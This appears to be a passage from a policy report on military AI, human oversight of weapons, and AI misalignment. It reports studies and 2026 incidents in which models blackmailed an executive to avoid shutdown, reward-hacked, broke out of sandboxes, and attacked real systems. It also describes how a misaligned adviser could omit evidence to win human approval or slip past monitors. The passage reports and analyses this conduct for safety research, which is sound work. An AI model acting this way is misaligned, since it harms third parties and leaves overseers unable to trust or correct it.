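The six-week delay is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no competitor can risk slowing down alone. It is weaker evidence against Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can use its lead to take more time on safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. It would use up a larger share of a lead over American rivals, which Amodei says are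 rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei does not expect voluntary delays to be enough. He wants governments to require independent testing, and to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would slow every company it covered, so none would lose ground to the others by obeying it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call.

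But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this expresses high enmity, and the higher the enmity, the less safety a leader can maintain with the same lead.

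## Human judgment as the remedy

Governments that are hurrying to put AI into their militaries usually promise that people will still decide when to use force. These promises differ in which decisions they cover and whether anyone could enforce them.

### What the rules require

The main American rule for conventional weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a vessel into the strait with orders to sink missile boats has exercised some judgment, even if software selects the boats. The Pentagon decides whether that level is appropriate. Human Rights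 Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) criticized the department for keeping the ambiguity of the earlier version.

The directive also requires weapons to perform reliably under realistic conditions. They must operate within a limited area and allow people to stop them, according to a letter from the American senator Ruben Gallego (Gallego, 2026). But the directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. New orders could therefore take the human out of the loop without any change to the weapon.

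The directive binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to do so within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, which quotes the order. Gallego asked what would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing. A defense official replied more generally in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is a stronger promise than the one in the 2023 text.

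Separate statements cover nuclear weapons:

| Statement | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| Joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement in the same kinds of action | Which actions are critical, and how other states could check |
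| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The warnings, plans and advice that lead up to the decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision | How to test for this, and what happens if a system fails |

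All four are policy statements with no inspections or penalties. The American and allied versions from 2022 are the broadest, because they also cover the information a leader receives. The Biden-Xi statement would still allow the case Lin described, in which everything the leader knows about an attack comes from software.

Horowitz suggests building on these statements with an agreement that would ban automatic launch systems but allow AI in early warning. But he expects the states that most need the rule, those with the least secure nuclear forces, to be the least willing to sign.

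No worldwide rule on autonomous conventional weapons exists yet. In September 2026, after three years of talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. One element requires "control and human judgment", so that the use of these weapons complies with the laws of war. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, had "human judgement and control". The change matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Greece preferred the old wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

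Governments already disagree about what the phrase requires. Turkey said in another United Nations transcript that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not call for constant direct control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a record of a preparatory meeting, Russia wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the text had lost important paragraphs.

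On November 21, the convention's 128 parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. The decision places no limit on any military. It also doesn't cover nuclear command, because the convention deals with conventional weapons.

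### What makes an approval more than a formality

Suppose the navy requires an officer on shore to approve every shot its vessels fire. This puts a human in the loop, but whether it changes which ships the vessels sink depends on the officer's time, information, competence and authority.

If *n* officers are on duty around the clock and must rule on *N* targets a day, they have 1,440*n*/*N* minutes for each. Three officers with 1,000 targets have a little over four minutes for each. If better software finds 10,000 targets and the navy adds no staff, they have 26 seconds for each.

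The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in a 2026 paper that this happened to some extent in that year's war with Iran. It cites reports that AI let American forces choose targets at a pace that people alone could not have sustained. The campaign also produced targeting errors, and it remains unclear whether analysts could properly assess the software's recommendations.

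ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could get waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might stop an officer from approving a strike by reflex. But one officer could still approve 720 targets an hour, and five seconds is too short to check anything that is not already on the screen.

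More time to review a decision helps little without independent information. Suppose the software labels 1,000 ships as hostile and is wrong about 50 of them. An officer with a separate camera feed might catch 40 of the mistakes, while one who sees only the label and a confidence score might catch five. A second officer at the same screen would probably miss most of the mistakes the first one missed.

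Competence includes knowing where the software is likely to fail. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse over Germany or Russia because the landscape is different. An officer who does not know where the training images came from has no reason to be more careful in one place than another. ARI therefore proposes that suppliers document a model's training data and known failures before they receive a contract.

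Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse. Petrov could report a malfunction in 1983 because his job was to judge the warning as well as pass it on. If the officer on shore would face a court-martial for letting a missile boat through, but could partly blame the software for sinking a ferry, approving the attack is the safer choice for the officer. The defense official quoted by NOTUS put responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the human operator and the chain of command. This is reasonable if operators can really refuse, but otherwise they take the blame for decisions they could not have made differently.

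Militaries often adopt autonomous weapons for situations in which these conditions are hardest to meet. According to ARI, the military case for autonomy is strongest when the enemy jams radio links, because a vessel that needs human approval would then be useless. But with the links jammed, nobody could stop an autonomous vessel from making a mistake.

### Too much trust and too little

Even an officer with time and good information may not use them. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had none. Horowitz quotes their finding that those without the aid did better at monitoring.

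People with the aid made errors of omission, missing events because the aid had not pointed them out. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. In the strait, an officer would make an error of omission by overlooking an attacker the software had not flagged, and an error of commission by approving a shot at a ship that the camera clearly showed to be a ferry. The experiment is good evidence that a person working with a machine can do worse than a person alone, but a laboratory task cannot show how often this happens in combat.

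Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and participants' general trust in AI also affected the results.

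The participants were members of the public whose mistakes could not kill anyone, so trained officers might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to worry that short training courses could make wary beginners overconfident.

Horowitz (2026) extends this idea from individuals to whole militaries, whose trust in a technology may pass through three stages:

1. **Overtrust.** Early enthusiasm runs ahead of what the technology can do. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage, because a military may rely on algorithms for early warning or take chances in a crisis because it believes its surveillance is better than it is.
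2. **Undertrust.** The technology improves, but accidents and disappointment have made people wary. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones, which probably hurt their army's performance. A military at this stage might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.
3. **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

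The model is rough, and Horowitz notes that some technologies don't go through the early stage of enthusiasm. He also thinks that trusting automated systems slightly too little might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

It is difficult for officers to learn how much to trust software that keeps changing. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for fielding new models, the navy may have replaced a model by the time an officer has learned its weaknesses. In nuclear warning, officers would get almost no feedback on whether they had trusted the software too much.

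An inspector would also struggle to tell whether an officer is well calibrated. Suppose the software is right about 95% of contacts and the officer, working alone, about 85%, and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 contacts they will disagree about 185 times, with the software right in about 142 of those cases and the officer in about 43. An officer who always insisted on their own view would make more mistakes than the software alone. To help, the officer must recognize some of the 43, but will rightly defer most of the time. An inspector who sees that an officer almost never refuses therefore cannot tell good judgment from routine approval. The inspector could test for this by inserting known mistakes into exercises and counting how many the officer catches.

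### Who sets the limit

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a company could limit how the Pentagon used its models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions, and Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March.

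A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and that a military that depends on a supplier's permission could lose that permission in the middle of a war. The department could also point out that it already had a directive on autonomous weapons.

But "any lawful use" is a weak limit where there is little law. No treaty specifically bans fully autonomous weapons, and the directive is a policy the department can change. Three months after Anthropic went to court, the president ordered the department to rewrite the directive. A contract was one of the few limits the Pentagon could not revise alone, but it was fragile because the department could look for another supplier and Anthropic could change its own terms.

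A law would be harder to change than a directive or a contract, and voters can remove the legislators who write it. ARI wants Congress to act soon because a rule is harder to impose once armed forces depend on the systems it would restrict.

The safeguard in dispute covered only part of what AI does in targeting. ARI cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran through Maven, a Pentagon system in which software finds possible targets and humans decide what to do about them. A ban on fully autonomous weapons permits this because a person makes the final decision, but the software still strongly influences which targets that person considers.

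### Decisions that never reach a person

A human veto can stop a bad recommendation when the person holding the veto can see that it is bad. If a vessel's software proposes sinking a ferry and an officer can see the ferry on camera, the officer can refuse, whether the proposal came from a faulty classifier or a misaligned objective. The veto is less effective against a misaligned system that controls what the officer sees.

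Suppose three separate reports show that a ship is a ferry, and the software that summarizes reports for the officer omits 5% of them at random. It would omit all three in only one of every 8,000 such cases. Now suppose developers trained the software on officers' past decisions, and it learned to get its recommendations approved. When it recommended firing on the ship, omitting all three reports would serve that objective every time. An officer with enough time, the right training and full authority to refuse would still approve the shot, because the summary would leave out the evidence that the ship was a ferry.

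The software could have this effect without hiding anything, by offering three options, two of them plainly bad, and leaving the officer to choose the third. A program that was merely bad at planning might produce the same list by accident, but its errors would favor different options at different times, so officers would have a better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

A system could also act through many small steps. Suppose a navy lets an AI agent manage supplies and patrol routes, and requires human approval for any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a clash. The agent takes 200 actions, each with a 0.5% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one clash is about 63%, though no single action needed approval. Officers could reduce the danger by limiting the total risk, but someone would have to estimate the risk of each step, and perhaps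 only the agent would have the data to do so.

Rules that require human judgment for firing weapons or deciding on nuclear use would also not cover most of these steps. An agent that moves fuel, rewrites patrol schedules or summarizes intelligence does neither, but its work could bring two fleets into contact.

Human control could still limit the damage. If an officer needs two minutes to approve each shot, a misaligned system can cause at most 30 wrongful shots an hour through that officer, whereas 40 vessels firing on their own could launch 240 missiles in three minutes. The system must also mislead the officer each time. If each attempt carried an independent 2% chance of discovery, the chance of discovery by the hundredth attempt would be about 87%. A system that could tell when it was likely to be caught would lower that chance, but it might have to pass up many opportunities.

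Human judgment is the strongest remedy for decisions that are rare, distinct and enormous. A nuclear launch requires several people to act, and small logistical changes, such as rerouting fuel, cannot add up to one. A misaligned AI adviser would have to convince a leader that an attack was under way or that striking first was wise, and officers with their own radar data might contradict it. Human judgment is a much weaker remedy in intelligence, logistics and cyber operations, where software makes thousands of small choices and nobody expects to review each one.

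Navies could extend human judgment to the earlier stages by having officers check some of what the software leaves out. Suppose the software dismisses 10,000 radar contacts a day as harmless, and an officer examines the raw data for ten of them, chosen at random by a separate program. If one in 1,000 of those dismissals is wrong, the officer will take about 100 days on average to find the first mistake. That may be soon enough on a peacetime patrol, but a crisis in the strait would be over long before then.

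## AI as a faulty tool or as an agent with its own goals

Security analysts usually treat AI as equipment that can fail, so most of the remedies they recommend are designed to deal with mistakes. AI safety researchers think some AI systems are better described as agents, meaning systems that choose actions to bring about a result and keep adjusting them until they get it. Spot checks on a vessel's radar software, for example, help if the software makes mistakes, but they help less if it has learned to get its output past the checks.

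### The misalignment argument beside escalation analysis

The table sets each step of the misalignment argument beside the closest idea in escalation analysis:

| Step of the misalignment argument | Closest idea in escalation analysis |
|---|---|
| Developers train capable systems instead of programming them | A close match: Scharre and CSET both worry that operators cannot predict what opaque systems will do |
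| Such a system may learn a goal that nobody intended | None in the classic texts, where a weapon hits the wrong target because something has failed |
| Many goals make power, and resistance to correction, useful | None for machines; only governments and officers seek power |
| Testing may miss the problem | Half a match: tests miss conditions nobody thought of, but no weapon behaves differently because it is under test |
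| Humans may permanently lose control | A milder version: commanders lose control of a weapon, or leaders of a crisis, usually for a short time |

The gaps exist because Schelling, Posen and the RAND researchers wrote about missiles, submarines and radars, which have no goals of their own. Any deception in their work is by people. Even *AI Accidents* barely mentions the possibility that an AI system could learn to resist control.

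The closest parallel to a disobedient AI in the older literature is an officer who launches a strike without permission. Armed forces guard against this by requiring two people to act together, which works because two officers rarely both want to launch an unauthorized strike. The same rule would give less protection if it relied on two copies of one AI model, because both would share any objective the model had learned.

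RAND has since given the missing steps a heading of their own. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee what might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or greater ability across a wide range of mental tasks:

1. **Wonder weapons.** One country suddenly gains a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to answer in kind.
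2. **Systemic shifts.** Countries that adopt AGI well gain power over those that don't.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI explains to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons.
4. **Artificial entities.** An AGI acts beyond human control, and may resist being turned off because staying on serves its objective.
5. **Instability.** Governments racing toward AGI misjudge one another and arm or strike first.

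Artificial entities and instability are separate problems because either can occur without the other. Two governments could go to war over an AGI that neither ever builds, and an AGI could escape control in a world without rival states. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) connect the two problems in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that people need a way of living with AI that leaves them meaningful agency, and that rivals need enough stability among themselves to create that way of living.

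RAND has also run an exercise on the fourth problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers. Goldstein, at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly separates people who misuse AI from models that "attempt to go rogue" in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. The two groups of writers are therefore less clearly divided than they were in 2016, though including a problem on a list does not establish how likely it is.

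### The case for the tool view

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would take artificial entities off the list. His *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) borrows an economic model that divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. On this account, today's AI automates prediction, which means using stored information to fill in missing information. A weather program can give the chance of rain, but it cannot decide whether you should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet. People still have to judge what matters and what to risk for it.

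As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable. Companies get both with the help of stable institutions, such as technical standards, contracts and courts. War undermines both data and judgment because wars are rare and supply little data, enemies deceive each other, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

Lindsay goes through eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. War comes close to meeting only one, a tolerance for error, and nuclear operations lack even that. Another condition is that the pattern a system learns should not change quickly, so if AI speeds up war, as in the flash-war argument, it also becomes less reliable.

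The computer scientist David Parnas made a similar argument in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising the Reagan administration's missile-defense program. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Military software usually became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, and helicopters carried some of them to Navy ships to do so. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for such repairs.

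Lindsay therefore expects military AI to work best in logistics, administration and personnel, where war most resembles peace. Even there, he thinks it will make armed forces depend more on people, who must supply the data, repair the systems and decide what to do with the results. He does not expect war at machine speed ever to arrive.

Lindsay (2025) has since applied the argument directly to AGI in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, putting the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase that computers "don't give a damn". He distrusts what companies and defense contractors say about the hope or the fear of AGI because they can profit from both. He worries less about AGI than about leaders who overrate AI and stumble into long wars that it fails to win.

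In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make a related case about policy. According to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), they argue that Washington and Silicon Valley are entranced by superintelligence while China concentrates on steady progress and widespread adoption, and that the United States should put practical uses first. If AGI is far off, the same priorities make sense for safety, and systems already in use, such as the classifier aboard the vessel, deserve attention before systems that nobody has built.

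Horowitz also gives a methodological reason for studying only systems that do a specific task: people keep changing the definition of AI. Scholars once thought that a computer able to win at chess would be intelligent, but when one did, they called it programming, and the same happened with Go. An analyst who writes about "AI" in general may therefore be writing about whatever computers can't do yet, whereas a claim about missile-warning software can be checked.

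Much of this still holds. Nobody has solved the shortage of data on real wars, and most military AI is narrow enough that calling it an agent would explain nothing. But Lindsay's near-zero estimate is for a single system that exceeds people in *all* areas of thought. Carlsmith's misalignment argument requires only systems that plan well and are very good at the tasks that bring power, even if they are very bad at other tasks.

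The point about judgment has a similar weakness. Lindsay defines judgment as ranking outcomes and setting the payoffs of choices. A system can learn such a ranking without caring about anything. The radar classifier treats a missed attack as worse than a false alarm because its training penalized missed attacks more heavily. Training that can instill this ranking can also instill one the developers did not choose.

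Horowitz sets aside AI that can follow broad instructions and work out its own ways of solving new problems. That boundary has become harder to keep because the Pentagon is rushing to adopt commercial models that companies sell largely for their ability to do some of this.

### An unreliable planner and a misaligned one

Lindsay considers logistics one of the most promising uses for military AI, and CNAS's *Off Target* uses it to show how a misaligned system differs from an unreliable one. An unreliable program wastes some resources, whereas a misaligned one may steadily create a weakness that an enemy can use.

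Suppose the navy must keep a forward port near the strait supplied with fuel, and tries two planning programs. The first is unreliable. Each day it sends 10 tonnes too much or too little, at random, so its errors mostly cancel out. After *n* days the typical total error is 10√*n* tonnes, or about 100 tonnes after 100 days.

The second program has learned the wrong objective. The navy wanted it to put fuel where ships would need it, but trained it on peacetime records, in which ships took nearly all their fuel at the home port. The program learned to keep the home port full, which had the same result in peacetime. Once the fleet moves to the strait, the program holds back 10 tonnes a day from the forward port. Each daily error is the same size as the first program's, but every one is a shortfall, so after *n* days the port is 10*n* tonnes short.

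| | Unreliable planner | Misaligned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime tests | Off by 10 tonnes every day | Perfect score |
| After 100 days in a crisis | About 100 tonnes over or under | 1,000 tonnes short |
| The same, after an upgrade that doubles its ability | About 50 tonnes over or under | 2,000 tonnes short |
| After officers send 300 extra tonnes to the forward port | The fuel stays there | Later deliveries shrink until the home port has made up the difference |

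A navy that chose a planner by its test results would buy the misaligned one. Upgrading that planner makes the problem worse because a better planner finds more fuel to hold back. The program can also undo the officers' correction without having any representation of them, much as a thermostat turns up the heating when somebody opens a window.

An ordinary bug can also produce errors that add up. If a program confused short tons with metric tons, it would send about 9% too little fuel every day. But peacetime tests would reveal this bug, and if officers added fuel to make up the shortfall, the program would not cut later deliveries to cancel it out. A steady error is therefore weak evidence of a wrong objective, much weaker than an error that returns after people correct it.

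Researchers call the planner's fault goal misgeneralization. Carlsmith's maze-runner had the same fault. Its reward was correct, but training never separated the intended goal from something that accompanied it. *Off Target* describes a real experiment in which an agent always found a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course and kept running there after the researchers moved the coin.

A flawed reward can have a similar result. In another experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Unlike the arm and the obstacle-course agent, large language models have a concept of deception, since their training data includes a great deal about it. CNAS thinks this makes deliberate concealment a real concern with these models.

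The working paper also predicts that misalignment will be more likely in military use. Conflict creates unfamiliar conditions, in which a wrong goal becomes apparent. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces need systems that keep secrets, deceive enemies and use force, but only when authorized. It is hard to teach a model to deceive an enemy without making it more willing to deceive its own side.

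### What tests of newer models found

CNAS relies mainly on studies of commercial models from 2025. In one, Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. When the emails revealed an executive's affair and the same executive's plan to shut the model down, the model regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics reasonably called the scenarios contrived, and CNAS accepts that models had behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use. But milder deception also appeared in realistic conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented citations or reported work it had not done, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user.

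The paper attributes part of the problem to a change in training. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It also rewards any trick that earns the score, and using such tricks is called reward hacking. Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat in this way may become more likely to deceive and sabotage in unrelated settings. This spread to other settings weakened when the developers described such cheating as acceptable during training.

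Safety training may not remove a fault a model already has. Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until they met a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behavior survived further training meant to remove it. Since the researchers planted that behavior, the experiment shows that such a fault can last, but it doesn't show that one would arise by itself.

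Evidence from late 2026 supports some of these findings and complicates others. In September, Anthropic published tests based on real incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. One test gave the model a security exercise it could solve only by exceeding its permitted limits. Another gave it a coding task with an incentive to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in.

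| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% of runs | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 (newer) | About 30% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (newer) | About 30% | 0% |

If these figures are representative, newer models can behave better than older ones, and the claim that capability worsens misalignment applies only while the wrong objective stays the same. A separate test supported the concern about reward hacking. No current Claude model attacked another company in a simplified simulation of an earlier OpenAI incident, but a version that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

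It is less clear that the improvement would carry over to real use. In the replicated security exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they noticed they were being tested.

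Outsiders have had few ways to settle such questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. It has since promised the reviewers' organization, the evaluator METR, much wider access for a separate investigation of the incidents.

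*Off Target* recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. It also recommends exercises in which a team acts as a misaligned model, with the access the real model would have, to test whether the agency's safeguards would catch it. These exercises are especially useful because they don't require anyone to know whether the real model is misaligned.

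### The intrusions of 2026

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data there, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

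On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents. In each, the instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

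There is a good case for calling these events accidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the Hugging Face breach more a story about containment than about an attacker. Anthropic's first report likewise treated its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. A bad setting, a false instruction and a confused program would fit Perrow's theory well.

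Anthropic then tested whether the models were merely confused. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

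In September, Anthropic therefore revised its explanation. It now describes the behavior as misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued the task recklessly. It also regretted inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

Two other cases are hard to blame on an incorrect setting. The Medicare agent was assigned research, which gave it no reason to attack anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a British test of Mythos 5, the testers deliberately gave the model internet access. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

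The idea of an accident explains well how the models got out in Anthropic's own four cases. Viewing the models as agents better explains what they did next, because they kept finding new ways around obstacles for many hours. At one point Mythos 5 looked for money to buy something it needed for its task. Bostrom's thesis predicts this kind of behavior, since money helps with almost any goal.

These were still limited agents. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide their actions. One research model stopped by itself after identifying the systems as real, but it usually continued when the researchers reran the incident. The evidence therefore only partly supports the middle of the misalignment argument. The models had learned to prioritize finishing a task more than their developers wanted, but nothing suggests that they were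 seeking power for later use.

The models also did not have to hide anything for the checks to fail. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Its researchers also ran one of their AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

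### How a rival might have read them

Australia reacted angrily to the Medicare breach even though it is an American ally. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious about the delay.

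The timeline in Information Age would alarm anyone who relies on hotlines to prevent a war:

- **June 19:** The agent enters the portal.
- **August 12:** By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails an Australian government address meant for tips from the public. Nobody notices the message until the next afternoon.
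- **September 19:** The prime minister's office learns of the breach, 92 days after it happened.

If the portal had belonged to the rival in the strait, and the rival's security staff had noticed the intrusion in June, they would have seen an American system taking non-public data from a government server. They would probably have suspected espionage first. Rivals spy on each other all the time and seldom go to war over it, so in a quiet month the rival might only have protested.

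In a crisis, the same intrusion could look like preparation for an attack, especially if the agent had deleted records, as Opus 4.7 did at the company it attacked. If the rival asked American officials for an explanation, they could honestly deny any knowledge, because OpenAI had not yet found the incident. The denial would look like a lie once OpenAI disclosed the incident in September.

The rival would also want to know whether the intrusion would happen again. If it was an accident, the United States could correct the setting and say so. If it came from something the model had learned, every copy might do the same, including any the American military was using. Even an honest government might not know which explanation was true. If Washington had passed on Anthropic's explanation in July, it would have told the rival that the intrusions were closer to operational failures, and it would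 have had to retract that in September.

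## What the study of rival states adds to the misalignment argument

A government that cannot tell whether a rival's AI system will attack it again may act before it finds out. Many versions of the misalignment argument leave this decision out. They cover one developer and one AI system from training to takeover, while the other nuclear powers do nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model has several teams, but no team can attack another.

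Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that scholars of war, by contrast, have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI, which works only in specific domains. They list three dangers of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks: a rival may win, the race may start a war, or humans may lose control of the AI. The first two are old concerns in the study of arms races, and the third can make both worse.

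### Sabotage as deterrence

The best-known attempt to join the two subjects is by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. **A country hands AI research over to AI.** Suppose one system does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its developers run 10,000 copies. Even if this only made progress ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. The authors call the process an intelligence recursion.
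2. **Rivals are in danger whatever happens next.** If the country keeps control, it may gain weapons that nobody can resist. If it loses control, the AI threatens everyone.
3. **Rivals therefore sabotage the project.** They do not need to know which of the two outcomes is coming.
4. **Governments expect this, so none of them makes a bid for dominance.** The authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

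The second step of the argument is that misalignment gives states a motive to act. Even a country that trusted its neighbor never to attack it would have reason to fear that the neighbor could lose control of its AI.

Sabotage could begin with spying on developers' phones and messages. A government could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. It could also openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, bomb them, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think a country could not easily protect its data centers by building them underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual.

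Under the proposal, governments would explain in advance which acts would provoke which responses, to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Countries would put large data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Inspectors would help distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. The inspectors might be AI systems that examine the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. The arrangement is meant to last only until states can agree on something safer.

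They mention two precedents for preventive action. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that preventive attacks are tempting than that governments carry them out.

### RAND's objections

Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND criticized the plan soon after it appeared. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and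 a misreading could start the war that the threats were meant to prevent.

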